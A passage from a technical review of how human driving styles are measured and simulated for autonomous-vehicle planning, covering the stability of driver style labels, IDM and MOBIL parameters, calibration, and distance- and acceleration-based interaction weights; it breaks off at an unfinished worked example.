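As a rough comparison, if each driver were assigned a class at random in each period, in proportion to the all-day shares, about 18% would get the same class all three times and about a fifth would switch between conservative and aggressive. Real drivers kept their class somewhat more often and switched between those extremes far less often. They seem to have a fairly steady place on a scale from cautious to aggressive, and many seem close enough to a class boundary to cross it. The study covered only one day, so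 it cannot show whether the same drivers would change class in the same way on another day.

A smaller simulator study, *Driving Style Recognition Based on Electroencephalography Data From a Simulated Driving Experiment*, found that driving styles were more stable. Thirteen participants kept one style throughout, eight moved between neighbouring styles, and two moved between the extremes.

Labels can also change within minutes. *Shareable Driving Style Learning and Analysis with a Hierarchical Latent Model* (2023) describes a motorway drive in which the label changed from aggressive to calm while the driver kept to a low speed, then to normal as the car turned onto an exit ramp. The last change probably had more to do with the ramp than with the driver. Even so, the driver the researchers described as aggressive drove more aggressively than the calm one, both in town and on the motorway.

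In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in driving came from stable differences between drivers. Sixty-three people, mostly under 30, each made up to four simulated motorway drives of about eight minutes. These differences accounted for 52–61% of the variance in measures that covered a whole drive, such as average time gap.

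The results were different when the researchers estimated the time gap each driver was aiming for in single episodes of close following. Differences between drivers accounted for only 16% of the remaining variance, compared with 29% for differences between drives by the same person and 55% for differences between episodes within a drive. Some of that 55% is measurement error, because episodes could be as short as 15 seconds. With episodes of at least 30 seconds, the drivers' share rose to 37%. An AV usually sees its neighbours for short episodes, so the behaviour it observes may depend more on the circumstances at the time than on who is driving.

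This also limits what any style model can add. Replacing one shared desired time gap with a separate value for each driver reduced the error in predicting new episodes only from 0.352 to 0.339. Three classes would probably reduce this error even less, since they contain less information than a separate value for each driver.

The surrounding traffic matters too. Participants kept gaps below 1.5 seconds for 28% of the time they spent behind cars, but only 13% of the time they spent behind trucks. A driver could therefore look more conservative because the vehicle ahead was a truck.

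There is less evidence on how mood and country affect driving. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which stress changed how drivers accelerated and braked behind another car. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares driving patterns across regions, but this does not show how one person would adapt to driving abroad. The researchers also set the class thresholds by hand, so a driver who is normal by one region's standards could count as aggressive by another's.

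### Is the label about the driver or the scene?

In *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng, Yu and colleagues checked how well the existing aggressive, normal and conservative labels in a public set of driving scenes matched the recorded human driving. The labels accounted for about 1% or less of the variation in peak acceleration and peak braking, whereas grouping the same scenes by speed accounted for 38–40%. The scenes labelled conservative often showed a car that was waiting. Their median speed was 0.45 m/s, and more than three-quarters of them were nearly stationary.

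The researchers then compared 16 "drivers" across the same scenes. For each measure of motion, they calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the total variance that lies between drivers:

| Measure | Share of variance between "drivers" |
|---|---|
| Sideways jerk | 0.460 |
| Jerk along the lane | 0.445 |
| Peak braking | 0.287 |
| Peak acceleration | 0.275 |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 0.167 |
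| Average speed | 0.005 |
| Mean of the six | 0.273 |

The mean share was about 0.27, and the share for average speed was almost zero. Zheng and colleagues attribute the speed result to road and traffic conditions. The short trajectories probably also contributed, because cars that start at the same speed have little time to change speed relative to each other.

However, most of the 16 "drivers" were driving programs, and the only human entry was a reference that pooled the recorded human driving. The analysis shows that different programs accelerate and brake in recognisably different ways, but it provides little evidence of how much people differ from one another. It does support the narrower point that researchers need to compare drivers in similar scenes before they attribute a difference to style.

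### A continuous value for each driver

If drivers differ by degree, a model can place them on a continuous scale. Chen, Lin and colleagues do this for intersections without traffic lights in *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025). Each simulated driver tries to minimise a total cost:

total cost = individual cost + w × safety cost

The individual cost penalises missing the destination, abrupt control and departing from a reference speed. The safety cost rises as vehicles get closer, especially if they are approaching each other quickly. The weight w is always positive but varies between drivers. It is large for conservative drivers and small for aggressive ones.

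As an invented example, suppose entering the intersection now has an individual cost of 1 and a safety cost of 2, while waiting has an individual cost of 4 and a safety cost of 0.5. A driver with w = 1 enters, because the total cost of entering is 1 + 2 = 3 and that of waiting is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. A driver with w = 3 waits, because the totals are then 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 for entering and 4 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5 for waiting. The decision changes at w = 2, which doesn't depend on any boundary between driver classes.

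A neural network estimates w from a map, one second of the vehicles' past motion and the driver's destination. The training method, deep fictitious play, improves each vehicle's plan in turn while holding the others fixed. It then adjusts the network to bring the planned paths closer to the recorded ones. In tests on two American intersections, the predicted positions were off by about 25 cm on average over three seconds. Replacing the individual weights with shared ones made the predictions slightly worse.

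That is modest support for individual weights. The model was also given information about where each vehicle was heading, which an AV would have to guess. High weights mostly went to slow vehicles and low weights to fast ones. This fits the intended meaning of w, but it could also reflect whether a car was stopping or already crossing. One second of motion is too short to tell these explanations apart, and the tests did not measure whether the same person would receive a similar weight at another intersection.

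*STAGE* (2026), by Liu, Liu and colleagues, learns a continuous score from comparisons. It is meant for adjusting an AV's own style, but the same idea could describe other drivers. For two examples of driving, A and B, with scores V(A) and V(B),

P(A is more aggressive than B) = e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

When two drivers are compared, the one whose score is one point higher has a 73% chance of being judged more aggressive. To avoid the cost of human judges, the researchers decided each comparison with a formula based on speed, throttle, closeness to other vehicles and lane position. The score avoids cut-offs but still depends on what the researchers chose to count as aggressive.

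### Several dimensions

A single scale from conservative to aggressive cannot describe a driver who is in a hurry but drives smoothly. *PersonaDrive* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paramedic with a critical patient and a firefighter on the way to a fire. Both are in a hurry, but only the paramedic needs to avoid jolts. *PersonaDrive* therefore uses separate scales for urgency and comfort, each with three levels, which gives nine "personas". Urgency mainly affects speed and distance covered, and comfort mainly affects jerk and cornering.

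Thirteen people matched examples to the nine personas with 85.7% accuracy, compared with about 11% for guessing. A language model had chosen the settings for the trajectories, and automatic checks had rejected those that did not fit the intended pattern. People can therefore recognise the two dimensions when designers build them in, but this does not show that real drivers vary along them independently.

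Questionnaires can describe driving style along more dimensions. *DISC* (2025) turns each person's 50 answers to the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory into eight numbers, then tries to predict those numbers from how that person drives in virtual reality.

Another option is to describe each driver by their mix of behaviours. *Driving Style Analysis Using Primitive Driving Patterns With Bayesian Nonparametric Approaches* (Wang, Xi and Zhao, 2017) divided the car-following of 18 drivers into short segments, without fixing the number of segment types beforehand. It then labelled each segment using three levels of distance, five of closing speed and five of acceleration, which gives 75 possible labels. A driver's style is described by how often each label occurs. This keeps far more detail than three classes but requires observing each driver for much longer.

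### What a planner loses with a class label

The Gaussian mixture gave Ben, the invented driver, a 60% probability of being normal and a 40% probability of being aggressive. Suppose normal drivers let a merging AV in 90% of the time and aggressive drivers 30% of the time. A planner that uses only Ben's most likely label calculates a 90% chance that he will yield. A planner that uses both probabilities calculates 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%. If the AV merges only when the chance is at least 80%, it will merge with the first planner but not with the second.

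Now suppose Ben speeds up a little, which an aggressive driver is twice as likely to do as a normal one. The probability that he is aggressive rises from 40% to 57%. His label changes from normal to aggressive, and the label-based estimate that he will yield drops from 90% to 30%. The estimate based on probabilities falls only from 66% to 56%. A planner that relies on labels may therefore start to merge and then back out because of one small piece of evidence.

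A class label also hides differences within the class. In the automated-truck study, the middle 80% of drivers had typical time gaps of about 1.0 to 2.4 seconds in close following. If "normal" meant 1.3 to 1.9 seconds, drivers at 1.31 and 1.89 seconds would share a label even though their gaps differ by 14.5 metres at 25 m/s. A driver at 1.29 seconds would get a different label from the driver at 1.31, although their gaps differ by only half a metre at that speed.

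A continuous value avoids these jumps, but without a measure of uncertainty it can mislead a planner. If a driver is equally likely to be aggressive or conservative, the average is "normal", which may be the least likely of the three. The planner needs the range of plausible values and their probabilities.

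## How is a driving style turned into a simulated driver?

To simulate a human driver, researchers need a rule for choosing an acceleration and a lane based on the surrounding traffic. Many use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) for speed and MOBIL for lane changes, and apply the same two formulas to every driver. An aggressive driver and a conservative one then differ only in the numbers that go into the formulas.

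### Speed: the Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), used the IDM to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It gives a driver's acceleration a as

a = a_max × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv ÷ (2√(a_max × b))

Here v is the driver's speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, measured from bumper to bumper, and Δv is the closing speed, which is positive when the driver is catching up. The other five quantities describe the driver:

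| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v₀ | Desired speed on an empty road |
| T | Desired time headway |
| s₀ | Gap kept at a standstill |
| a_max | Maximum acceleration |
| b | Comfortable braking |

The 1 in the bracket stands for full acceleration. The term (v/v₀)⁴ reduces it as the driver approaches the desired speed, and because of the fourth power, most of the reduction happens close to that speed. On an empty road, a driver at half the desired speed still uses 94% of a_max, while a driver at 90% of the desired speed uses 34%.

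The term (s\*/s)² compares s\*, the gap the driver wants, with s, the actual gap. Halving the actual gap quadruples this term. When the two terms add up to more than 1, the driver brakes.

The desired gap has three parts. The standstill gap s₀ matters mainly at low speed. The product vT is the distance the driver covers in T seconds. The third part adds room when the driver is closing in on the vehicle ahead. It adds less for a driver with a high b, who will brake late and hard.

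Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, give a "normal" driver a desired speed of 120 km/h, a time headway of 1.5 seconds, a standstill gap of 2 metres, a maximum acceleration of 1.4 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s². When this driver is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres behind a car at the same speed, the wanted gap is 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 metres. The actual gap is larger, so the driver accelerates at 0.65 m/s². If the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s instead, the wanted gap grows to 62 metres and the driver brakes at 0.93 m/s².

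### Lane changes: MOBIL

MOBIL stands for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes". It uses the IDM to calculate how a lane change would alter the accelerations of three drivers: the one considering the change (c), the new follower in the target lane (n) and the old follower in the present lane (o). Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, state its two conditions. Writing a′ for an acceleration after the change, the safety condition is

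a′ₙ ≥ −b_safe

and the incentive condition is

(a′_c − a_c) + p × [(a′ₙ − aₙ) + (a′ₒ − aₒ)] > Δa_th

The safety condition rules out lane changes that would force the new follower to brake harder than b_safe. Because the IDM takes closing speed into account, a fast follower needs a larger gap than a slow one. The incentive condition requires the benefit of a lane change to exceed the threshold Δa_th, which prevents changes for trivial gains. The politeness factor p sets how much the other two drivers' gains and losses count towards that benefit. At p = 0 the driver ignores them, and at p = 1 they count as much as the driver's own.

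In an invented example, a lane change would improve a driver's own acceleration by 0.8 m/s², make the new follower brake at 1.5 m/s² instead of holding a steady speed, and let the old follower gain 0.3 m/s². Together, the two followers lose 1.2 m/s². A driver with p = 0 counts only their own gain of 0.8 m/s² and changes lane if the threshold is lower than that. A driver with p = 1 also counts the followers' loss, which gives 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 m/s², and stays in lane.

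### Which numbers carry the style

Treiber and Kesting match three aspects of style to three IDM parameters. A high a_max makes a driver agile, a low b makes the driver anticipate, and T sets the following distance. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, a page on Treiber's simulation website, describes a "pushy" driver as one with a low T and high values of v₀, a_max and b. In MOBIL, a pushy driver has low politeness, a low threshold and a high b_safe.

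In 2008, Kesting and colleagues gave simulated aggressive, normal and timid drivers desired headways of 1.0, 1.5 and 1.8 seconds and desired speeds of 140, 120 and 100 km/h. They chose these values mainly because they were plausible, with some support from observed traffic and from German road authorities, who recommend a headway of 1.8 seconds. They also suggested varying each parameter randomly by about 20% within each style, so that drivers of the same style would not be identical. Selvaraj and colleagues later used the same three headways to label real drivers in highD.

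Later papers use very different numbers. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) simulates human drivers to train AVs to cooperate near motorway ramps. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (Mu, Zhang and Park, 2026) simulates them to train AVs to form platoons, groups of communicating vehicles that travel close together. The table compares their settings.

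| | Valiente: aggressive | Valiente: normal | Valiente: conservative | Mu: aggressive | Mu: normal | Mu: conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (s) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| s₀ (m) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| a_max (m/s²) | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| b (m/s²) | 12 | 7 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| p | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Δa_th (m/s²) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
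| b_safe (m/s²) | 12 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Steady gap at 20 m/s (m) | 12 | 25 | 74 | 24 | 36 | 47 |

The last row comes from the IDM itself. In steady traffic, the acceleration and the closing speed are both zero, and the formula reduces to

s = (s₀ + vT) ÷ √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

At 20 m/s with a desired speed of 30 m/s, the square root is 0.896. Valiente's aggressive driver therefore keeps a gap of (1 + 20 × 0.5) ÷ 0.896 = 12 metres, the normal one (2 + 20 × 1) ÷ 0.896 = 25 metres, and the conservative one (6 + 20 × 3) ÷ 0.896 = 74 metres. Mu and colleagues use a desired speed of about 20 m/s, but the table uses 30 m/s for both papers so that the gaps are comparable.

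Mu's aggressive driver keeps almost the same distance as Valiente's normal driver. The conservative gap is six times the aggressive gap in Valiente's paper and twice the aggressive gap in Mu's. Measured in time, Mu's gaps run from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds, close to the 1.0 to 2.4 seconds that covered the middle 80% of drivers in the automated-truck study. Valiente's gaps run from 0.6 to 3.7 seconds, so the aggressive and conservative styles in that paper would both be unusual among those drivers.

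The two aggressive drivers can also react in opposite ways to the same traffic. Suppose each is travelling at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a car moving at 20 m/s, and has a desired speed of 30 m/s. Mu's driver brakes at 5 m/s², while Valiente's accelerates at 0.4 m/s². A result for "aggressive drivers" in one paper may therefore not hold for those in the other.

Neither paper gives aggressive drivers a higher desired speed. Valiente and colleagues set it to 30 m/s for every human driver, and Mu and colleagues vary it by about 10% regardless of style. On an empty road, aggressive and conservative drivers would eventually drive at similar speeds, even though many studies of real traffic treat speed as a main sign of aggression.

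Mu's conservative driver needs a benefit of more than 2 m/s² to change lanes but can accelerate at no more than 0.8 m/s². As a side effect, when following at a steady speed, this driver can never gain enough from a lane change to justify it by that gain alone. It will normally change lanes only when it is already braking or when the move helps another driver.

### Could a real car drive like this?

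The most extreme values describe cars that are rare or do not exist. Kesting and colleagues calculated that a driver with an a_max of 1.4 m/s² takes 23 seconds to reach 100 km/h from a standstill, and one with 3 m/s² takes 10.5 seconds. By the same formula, Valiente's aggressive driver takes about 5 seconds, as a sports car would. At 20 m/s on an open road, this driver would still accelerate at 5.6 m/s², which would require about 170 kW at the wheels of a 1,500 kg car, more than a typical family car can deliver. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* gives 0.8 to 2.5 m/s² as the realistic range for a_max, and about 2 m/s² for b.

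The braking values are harder to defend. In the tests in *Driver Braking Performance in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, drivers reached maximum decelerations of 6.9 to 9.1 m/s². Valiente's aggressive driver has a comfortable deceleration of 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver even on a dry road. Even the normal driver's 7 m/s² falls within the range of those maximums and is far above the 1.5 m/s² that Valiente's paper lists as typical for the IDM.

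The parameter b mainly controls how late a driver starts to brake for slower traffic, rather than setting a constant braking rate. As a driver approaches a stopped vehicle, the IDM lets the braking build up towards b, so a driver with a b of 12 m/s² starts so late that stopping requires braking near or past the limit of the tyres' grip.

The b_safe of 12 m/s² also permits lane changes that force the driver behind to brake harder than a real car can. Kesting and colleagues point out that MOBIL excludes crashes from lane changes as long as the car-following model is crash-free, but this holds only if the simulated cars can brake as hard as the formula requires.

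Valiente and colleagues found these values by searching in simulation. They ran many combinations of parameters, scored the resulting driving with the closeness and degree measures from CMetric, and kept combinations that produced aggressive, normal and conservative behaviour. These measures do not penalise a car for accelerating impossibly hard or following too closely, so the search did not rule out either.

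Exaggerating driving styles may help an AV cope with unusual drivers, because it trains against a wide range of behaviour. But the AV can also learn the wrong responses if the simulated cars around it brake and accelerate in ways no real car does.

Extreme values at the cautious end can be just as misleading. Suppose an AV merges 30 metres in front of Valiente's conservative driver, with both vehicles at 25 m/s. The gap is not shrinking, but the IDM makes this driver brake at 6.8 m/s², close to an emergency stop. A careful person would more likely ease off and let the gap grow. In an experiment that counts hard braking, this overreaction could make a reasonable merge look dangerous. Treiber and Kesting list overreaction to vehicles that cut in as a known flaw of the IDM and point to a modified version that corrects it.

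The second flaw they list is that gaps become too large near the desired speed. Valiente's normal driver has a T of 1 second, but at 95% of the desired speed the steady gap is 71 metres, or about 2.5 seconds. Treiber and Kesting note that some real drivers leave more room at such speeds, but T alone is then a poor guide to how closely a simulated driver follows.

### What fixed numbers leave out

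An IDM driver responds instantly, while a person takes about a second. Mu and colleagues add a delay of 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 16 metres. The delay may matter less than that distance suggests. Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, added a reaction time to the IDM and found that the model did not reproduce the behaviour of three real drivers any better. They concluded that people make up for slow reactions by anticipating what the car ahead will do. Simulated cars did crash when the delay exceeded a critical value, which was somewhat shorter than the driver's time headway (T). A 0.8-second delay would therefore be risky for a simulated driver with a T of 0.5 seconds.

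Inattention is a more serious omission. An IDM driver always knows the exact gap and closing speed and is never distracted. Kesting and colleagues warn that such models assume rational drivers who avoid collisions, and that any simulated crashes have no explanatory or predictive power. A low crash count among such drivers is therefore weak evidence about crashes on real roads.

*Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) describes a car-following model that includes distraction and sensitivity to risk. The researchers needed driving-simulator data to set the parameters for both, because NGSIM records how cars moved but not whether their drivers were distracted. But people may follow more closely or take different risks in a simulator, where there is no real car in front of them.

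A simulated driver with fixed parameters also cannot change over time. Kesting and colleagues offer a simple way to model one such change, the longer headways that many people keep after sitting in a jam. Each simulated driver has a running average of speed relative to desired speed, with a memory of about five minutes. As this average falls from 1 to 0, the headway T rises to 1.8 times its normal value. A driver who usually keeps 1.5 seconds would keep up to 2.7 seconds after a long standstill.

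For a merging AV, the most important weakness of these models is how they represent drivers' responses to each other. In the basic IDM, a driver reacts only to the vehicle ahead in the same lane. Until an AV on the slip road moves across, a driver on the motorway neither slows down to let it in nor speeds up to keep it out. MOBIL does not add these responses, because Treiber and Kesting deliberately left out the stages in which drivers prepare for a lane change. Researchers can add a rule for yielding, but the style parameters in the table do not include one. Drivers with fixed parameters also do not learn that AVs usually give way, or become warier of an AV that has just hesitated.

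### Fitting the numbers to recorded drivers

Researchers can calibrate parameters by finding the values that best reproduce a recorded drive, instead of choosing them by judgement. Kesting and Treiber did this with three recordings, of three drivers, from a radar-equipped car on a one-lane road in Stuttgart. The recordings lasted between 250 and 400 seconds.

They started a simulated follower at the recorded gap and speed, moved the leader exactly as in the recording, and let the IDM drive the follower. They then compared the simulated and recorded gaps. One of their error measures was

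error = √(average of [(simulated gap − recorded gap) ÷ recorded gap]²)

A search program tried many sets of parameters, combined and altered the best ones, and repeated this until the error stopped falling. The researchers compared gaps rather than speeds because a small, persistent error in speed can add up to a large error in distance.

| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (s) | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.30 |
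| s₀ (m) | 2.33 | 2.82 | 1.52 |
| a_max (m/s²) | 1.23 | 0.98 | 1.56 |
| b (m/s²) | 3.20 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| v₀ (m/s) | 69.9 | 69.9 | 16.1 |
| Error | 20.7% | 26.2% | 13.0% |

These results use a measure that balances errors at short and long distances. All three values of a_max are well below the 7 m/s² and 3 m/s² of Valiente's aggressive and normal drivers. The parameters also do not rise and fall together as the style tables assume. Driver 3 had the highest acceleration, which suggests aggression, and the lowest b, which suggests caution. Three drivers are too few to reject the usual combinations, and the data did not determine b very precisely, but the result is a reason to measure the parameters separately.

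Individual parameter values did reduce the errors, which rose to between 27% and 41% when Kesting and Treiber simulated each driver with another driver's parameters. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) later reported smaller errors, of 8.3% to 12.5%, for the IDM and one other model on NGSIM data. The two studies used different roads and methods, so the smaller errors do not show that the models improved.

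Calibration can only estimate the parts of a driving style that appear in the recording. Traffic always held up drivers 1 and 2, so their recordings don't show how fast they wanted to go. Their desired speeds in the table, 69.9 m/s (about 250 km/h), are just the highest value the search allowed.

Short recordings are a more general obstacle to calibration. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) reports that a good fit needs complete data covering about 300 seconds, with no marked change in behaviour. Vehicles in highD and NGSIM are usually in view for far less time, and even those in I-24 MOTION are in view for slightly less when traffic is flowing freely. An AV calibrating a model to the car beside it will rarely observe that car for long enough.

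If a driver's behaviour varies, no single set of parameters will reproduce it exactly, however long the recording. Driver 3 stopped at three red lights and left gaps of 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 metres, so no single value of the standstill gap s₀ can match all three. Kesting and Treiber attribute a large part of their errors to this kind of variation.

Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025) argue in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* that a single set of parameters averages over different behaviours. At the same speed, gap and closing speed, a driver might brake gently, hold steady or accelerate to change lanes. The average of these may be something the driver never does, and several sets of parameters may fit that average equally well. Their version of the IDM has a separate set of parameters for each combination of driving mode, such as steady following,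 and traffic condition, such as stop-and-go. They estimate from the data when the driver switches between these combinations. When they fitted the model to highD, they found recognisable modes and switches. An AV using this model would have to estimate a neighbouring driver's current mode as well as their usual style.

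## Why are acceleration similarity and relative distance used as signals of interaction?

An IDM driver responds only to the vehicle ahead in the same lane. An AV on a busy motorway may have twenty vehicles within sensor range, and several could affect what it should do next, so its software must identify which ones matter. Relative distance is the usual signal, because a nearby car leaves less time to react and sensors measure distance well. Acceleration similarity, which is how closely two vehicles' accelerations match, is less established. A driver who follows another car copies its speed changes, so matching accelerations suggest a link that distance alone would miss. Both signals fail in predictable situations, and published methods that combine exactly these two are hard to find.

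### Which vehicles count

In their survey of social interaction between drivers, Wang and colleagues describe three common ways to choose which vehicles count as interacting. Researchers can check whether two vehicles' expected paths conflict. They can draw a region on the map or around the AV and include every vehicle inside it. They can also choose vehicles by task. For a change to the left lane, these are usually the leader in the current lane and the leader and follower in the left lane.

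Each method misidentifies some interactions. Checking for conflicting paths misses a driver who copies the car ahead by following it through a yellow light, because their paths don't conflict. Selecting every car within a region includes cars that don't affect the AV if the region is large, and omits cars that do if it is small. Choosing cars by task relies on rules that a researcher writes by hand, but real drivers differ in whom they watch.

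These methods also give only a yes or no on whether vehicles interact. An interaction graph can hold more detail. Like CMetric's graph, it has a point for each vehicle, but its links represent influence. Each link can have an interaction weight, a number that measures how strong the influence is. The AV's software can use these weights to take more account of some neighbours than of others.

Many prediction and planning programs use the weights to combine information from different vehicles. A graph neural network, for example, updates its description of each vehicle by adding in its neighbours' descriptions, each multiplied by its weight. A car with a weight of 0.4 contributes twice as much as one with a weight of 0.2. When the network repeats this step, each vehicle's description also picks up information from cars two links away.

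Those indirect links can be important. *Interaction-aware Lane-Changing Early Warning System in Congested Traffic* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2025) examines lane changes in drone recordings of a busy motorway near an on-ramp. In 56% of the moments when some pair of vehicles near the lane-changing car had a TTC below 5 seconds, the risk was between that car and a vehicle next to it. In the other 44%, the risk was between other vehicles, mostly ones farther ahead, where hard braking could spread back to the lane-changing car.

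### From distance to weight

The table compares five ways to turn a distance d into a weight. The 50-metre limit and the 20-metre scale are illustrative.

| Form | Formula | 8 m | 15 m | 49 m | 51 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 1 if d < 50, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear | 1 − d/50, but never below 0 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Inverse | 1/d | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.0204 | 0.0196 |
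| Exponential | e^(−d/20) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.086 | 0.078 |
| Gaussian, 4 m scale | e^(−d²/32) | 0.14 | 0.0009 | about 0 | about 0 |

A distance cut-off is the simplest way to decide which vehicles interact, and it remains common. *Graph Convolution-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) links an AV to every HDV within its sensing range. *DRIFT* (2026), a method for generating mixed traffic, selects neighbours within a fixed radius.

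With a 50-metre cut-off, a car that drifts between 49 and 51 metres away switches between full influence and none, and the AV's planned speed may change with it. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Graph Reinforcement Learning for Consistent Cognitive Decision-making in Heterogeneous Mixed Autonomy*, argue that these sudden changes make an AV's decisions less robust. When a car drops out of the graph, the total weight of each vehicle linked to it falls by the weight of that link. This fall is always 1 with a cut-off. With the linear weight, it is only 0.02 for a car that was 49 metres away, so the AV's software receives almost the same input before and after.

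An inverse-distance weight has no cutoff, but it grows without limit as the distance shrinks. This is a problem when distance is measured only along the road, because cars in neighbouring lanes can be almost level. Two cars 10 centimetres apart along the road would get a weight of 10, against 0.1 for a leader 10 metres ahead. In *Graph Convolution Networks for Probabilistic Modeling of Driving Acceleration*, Su, Beling and colleagues (2019) replaced inverse distances with three levels (far, medium and very close) to keep the training of their network stable. The levels cap the weight but bring back small jumps between one level and the next.

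An exponential weight stays between 0 and 1 and falls by the same proportion with every extra metre. Its scale depends on the modeller's judgement of how far a vehicle's influence reaches, and this choice can change the result completely. *Efficient Connected and Automated Driving System with Multi-agent Graph Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian curve with a scale of 4 metres and combines it with relative speed. Alone, this curve gives almost no weight to a car 15 metres ahead, even though most drivers on a motorway follow at a greater distance than that.

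Some methods also divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with exponential weights. The result is each neighbour's share of the total influence. It does not measure how strong that influence is, since a car 100 metres away on an otherwise empty road gets a weight of 1.

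The evidence that smooth weights improve predictions over a cut-off is mixed. Su and colleagues trained networks on the NGSIM I-80 recordings to predict a driver's acceleration, then used each network to drive a simulated car for ten seconds and compared its path with the real one. They tried yes-or-no links and inverse-distance links, with and without a memory of earlier moments. Yes-or-no links gave a smaller typical position error without memory (1.40 metres against 1.91), but inverse-distance links did better with it (1.63 metres against 1.86). Speed errors followed the same pattern.

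The test is also limited because it linked only vehicles less than 20 feet (6 metres) apart along the road. If that distance is measured between front bumpers, two cars in the same lane would be linked only when they were almost touching. The comparison is therefore mostly about vehicles alongside each other, and it gives little evidence about how to weight a leader 30 metres ahead.

No choice of curve solves the basic problem that a nearby car may be unimportant. Wang and colleagues give the example of two cars on either side of a motorway barrier. The cars may pass within a few metres of each other, but neither driver has any reason to react.

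### What acceleration adds

Suppose two cars are each 20 metres from the AV, one ahead in its lane and one in the next lane. Distance alone gives them equal weights. If the AV has been speeding up and slowing down with the car ahead but not with the car in the next lane, it is reasonable to suspect that the car ahead matters more. The same reasoning helps an AV work out which of its neighbours are following each other.

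The simplest measure is the difference between two accelerations at one moment, |Δa|. To turn it into a weight between 0 and 1, we can use the same exponential form as for distance:

similarity = e^(−|Δa|/1)

where the 1 is a scale of 1 m/s². Two cars braking equally hard score 1, and two whose accelerations differ by 1 m/s² score 0.37.

This measure needs no history, but it doesn't account for the follower's delay. Even an IDM follower, which has no reaction time, brakes later than its leader because the formula responds to the gap and closing speed, which take time to change. In the invented example below, the follower copies the leader perfectly after a one-second delay.

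| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follower's acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

At 1.0 seconds the drivers' accelerations differ by 2 m/s², so the similarity is 0.14. At 1.5 seconds the accelerations happen to match and the similarity is 1, but at 2.0 seconds it is 0.14 again, although the relationship between the drivers has not changed.

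Correlation over a window uses the whole series. It compares how far each car's acceleration is from its own average at each moment:

r = sum of (a₁ − average a₁)(a₂ − average a₂) ÷ √[sum of (a₁ − average a₁)² × sum of (a₂ − average a₂)²]

The correlation, r, ranges from −1, when the two accelerations always move in opposite directions, to +1, when they rise and fall together. It does not depend on how strongly each driver reacts, so a follower who brakes gently can still have a high correlation with a leader who brakes hard. But it does not account for delay. In the example, r is −0.35, which would suggest that the two drivers tend to do opposite things.

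Lagged correlation corrects this by comparing the leader's acceleration at each moment with the follower's a little later. With a lag of one second, r in the example is exactly 1. Researchers can try several lags and keep the one that gives the highest correlation. The sign of that lag also suggests who is following whom, which neither of the simpler measures shows.

Measuring acceleration similarity over a three-second window with a one-second lag requires four seconds of history, which an AV at the end of a slip road may not have. Short windows also produce chance matches, and trying many lags produces more. The right lag varies too. Kesting and Treiber concluded from their recordings that drivers make up for slow reactions by anticipating. An alert driver who can see past the car ahead may therefore brake almost as soon as it does.

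Measurement error is a problem for all three versions because acceleration is much noisier than position, as the NGSIM recordings showed. With a scale of 1 m/s², a false spike of 5 m/s² would cut the similarity of two cars with identical accelerations from 1 to 0.007. Smoothing removes such spikes but blurs the short, sharp changes that show which driver is copying the other.

### A worked example

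A simple way to combine the two signals is to multiply them:

w = e^(−d/20) × e^(−|Δa|/1)

The constants are again illustrative. With these values, an acceleration mismatch of 1 m/s² reduces the weight as much as an extra 20 metres of distance does.

Suppose the ego vehicle is braking at 1.2 m/s². Car B is 15 metres ahead in the same lane and braking at 1.5 m/s². Car C is 8 metres away in the next lane and accelerating at 0.4 m/s².

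| | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|
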